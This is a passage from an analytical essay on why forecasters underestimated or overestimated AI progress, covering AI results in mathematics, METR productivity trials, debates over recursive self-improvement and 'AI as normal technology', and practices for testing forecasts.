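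Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks one will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it.

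They reached 2027 in several ways. The median date was February 2027 when they kept only the runs of their computer model that matched the factor of 1.7. Adding an estimate that the factor had been 1.2 in May implied slower growth and moved the date later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but several use the same evidence about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

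The original estimate is also very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If AI contributes 80% of the speed-up, its effect could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 times (1.3^0.8 and 3^0.8). The lower figure would be much less surprising. When a result has less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the measurement could be wrong, and this measurement is a rough estimate for one company.

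The group's dates have moved in both directions. In February 2026, after the slower results for 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Nine months later, both expected the more advanced milestone of a superhuman researcher in 2027. Forecasters who habitually underreacted would tend to move their dates in the same direction each time.

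## How mathematicians and forecasters judged AI in mathematics

Mathematics is an unusually good test of AI forecasts because mathematicians can generally agree on whether a proof is correct. If they write it in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step, they only need to confirm that the code states the right problem. The best-known open problems are also older than today's AI companies, so nobody could have designed them to suit a particular model. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for solving each. People had solved one by 2025. AI solved another in September 2026, and a mathematician working with AI solved a third in November.

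### What forecasters expected

In December 2024 AI Impacts, the project that runs Katja Grace's surveys, asked AI researchers about unsolved problems of this kind. According to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, everyone who took part had published at a leading AI venue. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, answered a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025, and its *Wave 2* (2025) covers the answers of 277 experts. The panel also forecast the best score on FrontierMath, whose problems resemble ones that might take a doctoral student several days to solve. Todd has since compared several of these forecasts with the results.

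| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI researchers, 2024 | Median date of about 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Panel experts, 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| The same question | Todd | 7% by December 2027 | September 2026 |
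| Best FrontierMath score | Median panel expert, 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score | Median member of the public, 2025 | 50% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median date of 2054 would imply a chance of about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. Changes in wording can move the dates in such surveys by many years, but even a median of 2040 would have been much too late.

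The experts on the panel disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance of a solution by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. On FrontierMath, 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public.

Todd also reports having forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the dates in the panel's question as 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so the 32% may have been for the start of 2026, which would make the miss smaller.

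Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but technology executives make many bold predictions, so one success can't show whether he is a good forecaster.

Low forecasts had been correct until then. On Metaculus, 73 forecasters gave a median chance of 1% that an AI system would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems before July 2025, and none did (clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*).

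### The results of 2026

AI's record in mathematical research still looked modest in late 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought a specialist could have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

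Progress then sped up considerably. In the First Proof project, independent referees passed AI solutions to seven of ten unpublished research problems, according to *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026). In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems.

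On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for moving fluids can break down. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, says the work reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covers a dispute over the proof's origins, in which OpenAI denied all the allegations. In October OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems.

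AI made rapid progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In August an unreleased version of Claude failed to solve it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude did make progress on a related problem, improving a longstanding lower bound on the share of the relevant points, called zeros, that obey the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". By 19 October AI had proved a weaker version. Human experts had worked through that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

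On 20 November Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He published about 17 million lines of code but no paper. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof. Scientific American's article may have fairly described what was known in August, but it would have badly misled a reader who used it to predict the next few months.

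Even OpenAI seems to have been surprised by its own models. In a September interview (Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he never wanted to underestimate AI again.

### FrontierMath kept to its earlier trend

Progress on FrontierMath continued at nearly its past rate, so trusting that rate did not cause the panel's error. The best score rose from 1.03% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, which multiplied the odds of a right answer by 39 in 14 months. It then rose to 94% by September 2026, which multiplied the odds by 38 in 13 months.

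The survey gave panellists a starting score of 19%. The median expert's forecast of 75% implied only a 13-fold increase in odds over more than five years, so the experts were predicting a sharp slowdown.

Their written reasons confirm this. Those with low forecasts commonly argued that the fastest progress was over and that scores were reaching the flat part of the S-curve. That was an odd conclusion when the score was 19%, because a steadily improving system's score normally rises fastest at around 50%. One expert with a high forecast made this point.

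The match between the two periods is clearer in hindsight than it could have been in 2025. A score near 1% can depend on a few lucky answers, and scores might have stalled if the remaining questions had been much harder. But a forecaster who expected a slowdown needed some evidence for it.

### Why the panel expected so little

Panellists who gave the Millennium Prize question a low probability often argued that solving set problems is different from finding new ideas. One mathematician pointed out that olympiad problems are meant for gifted teenagers to solve in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others thought the Millennium problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and several thought AI would need an entirely new architecture. Todd gives a similar reason for the 7% forecast, having expected a larger gap between hard problems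 with known answers and genuinely new insights.

AI closed that gap in about nine months, going from solving 40% of FrontierMath to solving a Millennium problem. Either the problem needed less conceptual invention than the panellists thought, or AI was capable of more of it.

Many panellists with low forecasts also relied on a base rate. People had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year for the whole set. If that rate continued from September 2025, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures almost match the panel's medians. This may be a coincidence, and few panellists are likely to have done the calculation, but their near-term forecasts were no higher than one would expect from the human record alone.

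These forecasters took the outside view but chose the wrong class of past cases. The history of the Millennium problems shows how quickly human mathematicians solve them. The history of AI benchmarks was shorter and less obviously relevant, but it contained information about AI's abilities, which were changing. Panellists with high forecasts mostly ignored the human base rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

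The rules of the prize may have lowered some answers too. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many panellists with low forecasts thought this made the dates of 2027 and 2030 almost impossible to meet. Anyone who answered on that basis was predicting when the institute would award the prize, so their forecast is weak evidence of what they thought AI could do. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has a similar problem because it requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median date was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered.

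Professional attachment has much less support as an explanation. Panellists did not give it as a reason, though people rarely would, even if it had influenced them. It is more informative that computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public all answered the Millennium Prize question much as mathematicians did, although mathematicians had the most to lose. Attachment could still have mattered indirectly if outsiders deferred to mathematicians. One panellist cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

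By contrast, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Panellists with high forecasts often treated this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts generally did not mention it or dismissed such corporate statements. The low forecasters had good reason to be wary of a company promoting its own work, but a rival company solved the problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, about two months after the latest date Hassabis had suggested.

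### How mathematicians responded

The best figures on how young mathematicians reacted to AI come from an informal survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, report that over the previous couple of months, 69.9% had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. They write that AI had improved faster "than most of us were prepared for".

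The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October, so nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700 solutions. Brandenberger and colleagues warn that it was not rigorous, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Still, the respondents do not seem to have been denying an unwelcome change. Some worried that universities would cut research posts, and one felt that AI had made their earlier papers less valuable because it could now reproduce many of them in a single attempt. Others were unsure what to expect, including one who thought it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise or fall.

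The views of the wider profession are harder to find out. In October the mathematician Mark Hagen invited researchers to answer some open questions, but he says the exercise is not a rigorous survey (Hagen 2026, *Informal questionnaire for researchers*). One commenter asked for proper statistics because they knew what only a vocal few of their colleagues believed. When researchers don't know what their colleagues think, they can misread one another's silence.

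Senior mathematicians openly disagree about how capable AI will become at mathematics. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and that it would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, calls this prediction irresponsible, partly because he thinks it demoralises young researchers.

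Klainerman's main objection is that proving theorems is not the central purpose of mathematics. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks AI has done work like Abel's, but that there is no evidence yet that it can do work like Galois's. He also asks what score a system could be trained to improve if the goal were to invent calculus or the theory of evolution.

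This claim is narrower than the one many panellists made in 2025, which was that AI could not solve Millennium problems because it could not invent concepts. AI later solved one of these problems. Klainerman accepts that many of the AI proofs are correct but argues that they do not support Tsimerman's forecast. He may be right, but his position will be hard to test unless mathematicians agree in advance on what would count as an important new concept. A theory's value can take decades to become clear, as the value of Galois's did.

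### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a much broader conclusion from the same results. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic contributed to the change, but Patel describes the speed of progress in mathematics as a very important reason for it.

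Patel concedes that AI has done best at the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that there is little evidence it can ask profound new questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. AI companies also care less than mathematicians about understanding. They want methods that measurably improve models, and AI may be able to find these just by persistently searching and combining known ideas. Patel cites a researcher who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier because most of the necessary ideas already existed.

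The argument is plausible, but the mathematical results can't establish it by themselves. They are strong evidence that AI can solve well-defined problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about how many of the obstacles in AI research are problems of that kind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who knows about the same results, gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI surpassing human experts before 2029 above 50%.

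### Fields without quick checks

Checking can make a model useful even when most of its proofs are wrong. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being correct. After 500 attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one is correct (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), and software such as Lean can find it. Without a way to check the attempts, picking one at random gives only a 1% chance of success. Checking also helps developers train a model, because they can reward it for correct answers without paying an expert to read each one.

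Programming is similar when there are good automatic tests. AI research is less favourable, since testing an idea may require training a large model. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher said that a real milestone would be for AI to propose a new approach to training and show that it works at scale. The researcher expected such milestones to arrive more slowly because the feedback takes longer.

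Ordinary office work may be even harder for AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a commenter who uses AI at work all day objects that it performs far worse than the forecast of superintelligence suggests. Patel agrees that current models can't automate most white-collar jobs, because they lack basic abilities to learn as they go. METR's staff found a similar weakness when models designed new evaluations, a task that depends on judgement.

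In medicine, the delay comes from clinical trials rather than from AI. A successful drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from its first human trials to approval. The expert panel expected drugs discovered by AI to account for 5% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Even if AI suggested excellent drugs tomorrow, the 2030 forecast might still be about right, because patients would have to take the drugs for years before anyone knew how well they worked.

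## Bias or reasonable caution: the rival explanations

Many experts who underestimated AI gave reasons for expecting slow progress, and some of those reasons still hold in fields such as medicine. Blaming their forecasts on normalcy bias does not refute those reasons. Normalcy bias also can't explain why people who expected AI to transform work quickly have often been wrong.

### The case against the diagnosis

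A forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, and surprises get more attention than uneventful results. Suppose experts give each of 200 AI milestones a 10% chance of happening by a certain date. If they are perfectly calibrated, about 20 will happen. A writer who collects those 20 will have a long list of events that experts thought unlikely, and readers may never hear about the other 180.

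For most of 2026, a sceptic could say something similar about mathematics: out of thousands of open problems, the famous ones that AI solved might just have been those that suited it. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss in this way because it was already the most famous problem in mathematics, so nobody needed hindsight to choose it. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the challenge that people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, though he gives no tally. He adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. The proof shows that forecasters were wrong about an important milestone, but it doesn't explain why.

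Even when experts are plainly wrong, calling them biased does not answer their arguments. C. S. Lewis coined "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and skipping straight to explaining how they came to be wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to a well-known sceptical essay, opens by attributing the essay's popularity mainly to people's wish that it were true. It then criticises the essay's reasoning, and only those criticisms could show that the essay is wrong.

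The views of people who expect rapid progress can be explained away just as easily. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 over fears about AI, has attributed his worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen has called pessimists about AI naive or self-interested, but neither his remark nor Hinton's is evidence about how fast AI will improve.

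### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for expecting gradual change. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider normal. They expect AI to have a very large effect on society, but they reject the idea that it resembles a separate species that might become superintelligent.

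*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a discovery to its social effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Narayanan's slides of the same title list what slows each stage. For instance, a product must be reliable as well as capable, and factories had to reorganise before they could benefit fully from electricity. Faster laboratory progress does little to speed up the later stages, so Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades.

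The slides cite an estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. These figures are now old, but they show how large the gap can be between having access to a technology and relying on it.

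When asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025. This is status quo reasoning, but they explain what slows change down, and critics can examine that explanation. They also admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale."

So far, the economy has fitted their account, since AI had no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026 despite its progress on benchmarks and in mathematics. They also point to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like, in which he predicted the technology with remarkable accuracy but mostly got even the direction of its social effects wrong. But someone who expects AI research to speed up first and the economy to change later would also have expected an ordinary 2026, so the lack of upheaval so far is only weak evidence for either side.

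Software engineering is a better test, because AI is especially capable there and companies face few regulations. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. They argue that AI speeds up the building, but better models alone will not automate the other two. In September 2026 Narayanan observed that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers. Companies release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects that even if AI did every task that can be clearly specified, people would still have to do the rest.

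### The dispute over self-improvement

Critics reply that AI differs from electricity because it can help to improve itself. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 response to the essay, Scott Alexander predicted that AI would enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, with each generation of AI systems building a better one. He expects the resulting AI to be so capable that most arguments about what AI can't do will no longer hold.

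Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 that researchers were "nowhere close" to such a loop, and that even if one began, AI would still face limits that a better design can't remove. The first part of their answer looks weaker now that METR has estimated that AI helped Anthropic progress about twice as fast as before. But the estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

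In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that people should take self-improvement seriously and that his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past. The qualification is sensible, but it makes the framework hard to refute, because every year of gradual change supports it and a sudden break falls outside it. He also makes a bolder claim, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, which events could prove wrong.

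Narayanan and Kapoor also make a prediction that is easier to check. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there is no evolutionary reason for human forecasts to be as accurate as possible. They replied that human ability depends on training and tools as well as biology, and that the best teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. By July 2026, AI had probably matched superforecasters on one test. That is consistent with their prediction, but a clear and lasting lead for AI would contradict it.

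### Different readings of history

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements of this kind are less about AI than about how technology has changed in the past. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and contrast them with sceptics. In their view, the two camps differ on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technological progress is exponential, steady or heading for a plateau.

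The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree about the last of these. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but thinks a new one takes over as the old one levels off, so overall progress stays exponential. Modis thinks the whole sequence may be the middle of a larger S-curve.

Both methods have produced bad forecasts. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal production was doubling and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

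Fisher and Severini conclude that people who consider transformation inevitable bear a heavy burden of proof. They also warn that AI researchers who take AGI seriously are more likely to answer surveys about it. In one set of surveys, only 31% of those invited replied. If the people who replied expected faster progress than those who did not, the profession as a whole expected even slower progress than the surveys suggest.

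Their account explains disputes about the distant future better than disputes about next year. People who interpret the history of electricity differently can still check whether a FrontierMath score reached 75%. The experts on the forecasting panel were wrong about that score, whichever view of history is right.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Leading AI researchers have made overoptimistic forecasts since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

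In 2016 Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Narayanan's slides show that demand for radiologists is projected to grow for decades. He adds that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at anything in particular, so a job may be more than a collection of tasks. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

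Company leaders also predicted self-driving cars too early. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

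Reliability was one of the main obstacles. A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles can easily complete a flawless ten-mile demonstration. But someone who drives it 12,000 miles a year would experience about 12 such mistakes.

Some predictions that missed their dates came true soon afterwards. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's new code at 80%. By September, Narayanan thought many companies had reached roughly 100%. Amodei's dates were too early, but dismissing the idea as absurd was a bigger mistake.

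### The METR developer trial

The clearest evidence of experts expecting too much from AI comes from a randomised trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 software developers, who listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each of the 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average.

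| Who made the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| Developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore take 119 minutes with it, but the economists expected 61. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. The developers also knew their projects very well and had to meet high standards, so less experienced programmers might have benefited. But normalcy bias can't explain the experts' error, because they expected a large change that didn't happen. Even after doing the work, the developers believed that AI had saved them time.

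METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Neither result ruled out a slowdown, but both probably understate the benefit because some developers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

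People's own estimates are much higher. In spring 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically thought AI made them three times as fast. They thought it raised the value of their work less, by a factor of 1.4 to 2 depending on the wording of the question. For example, workers might use AI to build a chart that would once have taken days, but that they would never have thought worth making. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

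In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by contrast, everyone worked on the same problem, which was to make an AI training program run faster. People using the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, but it suggests that estimates of AI's usefulness quickly go out of date. The experts who overestimated AI's usefulness in early 2025 may have given estimates that were closer to correct for 2026.

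### Worst cases and commercial incentives

Some people who warn about AI may make the opposite mistake to normalcy bias by treating the worst outcome they can imagine as likely. The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised worst-case thinking in 2010, arguing that it replaces risk analysis with imagination.

An experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) shows how this can happen. Participants typically said they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The shock was frightening enough that its probability hardly mattered. This form of scope insensitivity makes small risks seem large.

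Under the earlier rule about probability and loss, a small chance of catastrophe can justify expensive precautions. But the size of the loss shouldn't affect the estimate of its probability. Someone who predicts AGI by 2028 because they want governments to be ready by then is presenting a warning as a forecast, and others can't score it fairly unless they know that.

Companies have different reasons to exaggerate. Salvaggio links claims about self-improvement to Anthropic's plan to go public at a $1.4 trillion valuation. Anthropic commissioned METR's estimate of how much the company's progress had sped up, which appeared about two weeks before the shares were due to begin trading. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.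 METR says it could still share its main conclusions freely. The redactions make the estimate hard for outsiders to check, but they do not show that it is too high.

Companies may also exaggerate what AI has already done. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts, which its founder, Jack Dorsey, linked to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider stories like this "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, are turning their essay into a book. Neither their arguments nor a company's data should count for less because of such interests, but readers have good reason to ask both sides for evidence that others can check.

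### Tests that could separate the explanations

Bias and reasonable caution can produce the same low forecast, but they make different predictions about the pattern of errors.

| Question | If bias caused the low forecasts | If caution was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Do errors run the same way in other fields? | Forecasters expect too little change in most fields | They err in both directions |
| Do answers change with scope? | Answers barely change with size or time span | Answers change roughly in proportion |
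| Are revisions too small? | Results keep landing beyond the revised forecast | Later errors have no consistent direction |
| Does extending the trend beat the expert? | Usually, and the expert gives no good reason to expect a change | Not consistently, or the expert had a good reason that proved wrong |
| Do people who want fast progress also guess low? | No, if wishful thinking is the cause | Yes, because they have seen the same evidence |

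In other fields, forecasters err by expecting too much change as well as too little. The forecasters who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, and economists predicted a recession for 2023 that never came. This is good evidence against a general habit of expecting too little change, but weaker evidence against normalcy bias, since a climate advance such as cheap hydrogen would hardly disrupt anyone's life. Comparing different questions about AI is more useful. So far the clearest errors have been about test scores, while cautious forecasts about jobs and GDP have been right. Normalcy bias should produce the reverse. However, the forecasts that imply the most upheaval are for dates that have not yet arrived.

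The evidence for scope insensitivity is mixed. AI researchers' dates for automating every task and for automating every occupation were 69 years apart, which is hard to defend. The expert panel set the yearly chance too low when it forecast whether AI would help to solve a Millennium problem, but it did take the time span into account. Its median answers for 2027, 2030 and 2040 imply yearly chances of about 4.5%, 4% and 6%, whereas scope insensitivity would have made the yearly chance fall sharply for the later dates.

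Forecasters have revised their predictions too little in some cases and too much in others. In 2022, superforecasters learned of a big jump on the MATH benchmark and still raised their forecasts too little. But after OpenAI announced o3 during the AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath went from too low to too high. Different people answered before and after the announcement, so this is only rough evidence of overreaction. If the monthly expert panel keeps repeating its questions, researchers could eventually apply the test that Coibion and Gorodnichenko used on inflation forecasts.

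Extending the trend would have given a more accurate forecast than the panel's on FrontierMath, where many panellists expected a plateau with little evidence for one. This is some of the best evidence that experts expected a slowdown too readily. But people who extended the internet traffic trend of 1995 and 1996 were wrong by a factor of about 10,000, so a forecaster who always trusts the latest trend will sometimes do far worse than a cautious expert.

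Someone who understands exponential growth does not necessarily expect an intelligence explosion. The introduction to Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) credits him with predicting the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people understood it, but he is sceptical about recursive self-improvement.

People with no obvious wish for slow progress have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. An OpenAI researcher was surprised by his company's models, and computer scientists and mathematicians gave similar answers about the Millennium problems. This suggests that shared evidence or methods caused much of the error. Company leaders, who gain most from rapid progress, were too optimistic, but they also had inside information, so it is unclear how much their wishes affected their forecasts.

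Researchers could test motives more directly by asking AI experts to forecast the same milestone after reading about either its benefits or its harms, assigned at random. In Meikle's version with the public, people were less willing to accept rapid progress when the statement mentioned a harm. If AI experts responded the same way, that would be much stronger evidence of normalcy bias than any number of low forecasts.

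### Practices that guard against both errors

Written forecasts guard against hindsight bias. The experts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* later recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had. Steinhardt's published forecasts let him see what he had missed about AI benchmarks, and the AI Futures Project could measure how far reality lagged behind its published scenario. Recording forecasts does not by itself improve later ones, but a short training course did improve accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

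It also helps to record separate forecasts for what AI can do, how widely people will use it and how much the economy will change. Hinton might have been more cautious about radiologists' jobs if he had forecast them separately from AI's ability to read scans. Asking forecasters for dates and describing growth in doubling times can reduce exponential growth bias.

Forecasters can also decide in advance what would change their minds. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that AI will automate most AI research by 2030. They also think AI has a 60% chance of passing a certain test by the end of 2027 if that automation is going to happen, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If AI passes, the sceptic should raise their forecast to 40%, because a pass is six times as likely if automation is coming by 2030. If AI fails, they should lower it to about 5%. Someone who expects automation can make the same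 commitment, which makes it harder for them to explain away a failed test.

People do not always keep such commitments. Tetlock asked experts how much they would change their views depending on how events turned out. Those who were wrong changed their minds much less than they had said they would, often arguing that they had almost been right or had only got the timing wrong. A written commitment at least lets other people notice when someone fails to keep it.

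Narayanan and Kapoor are trying something similar for AI. They plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system that identifies when agents cross thresholds for large real-world effects. They were also working with the *AI 2027* team on a statement of what the two groups agree on. The thresholds will be most useful if both sides say beforehand how much crossing one would change their forecasts.

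In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what would count as evidence. Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, used it to resolve a dispute with Matthew Killingsworth. Kahneman had found that happiness stopped rising above a moderate income, while Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. In 2023, working with Barbara Mellers, they reported that both had been partly right, because happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth or so of people.

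The method has had less success with AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups discussed their reasons and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and one of the best questions they found was expected to close the 20-point gap by only about one point.

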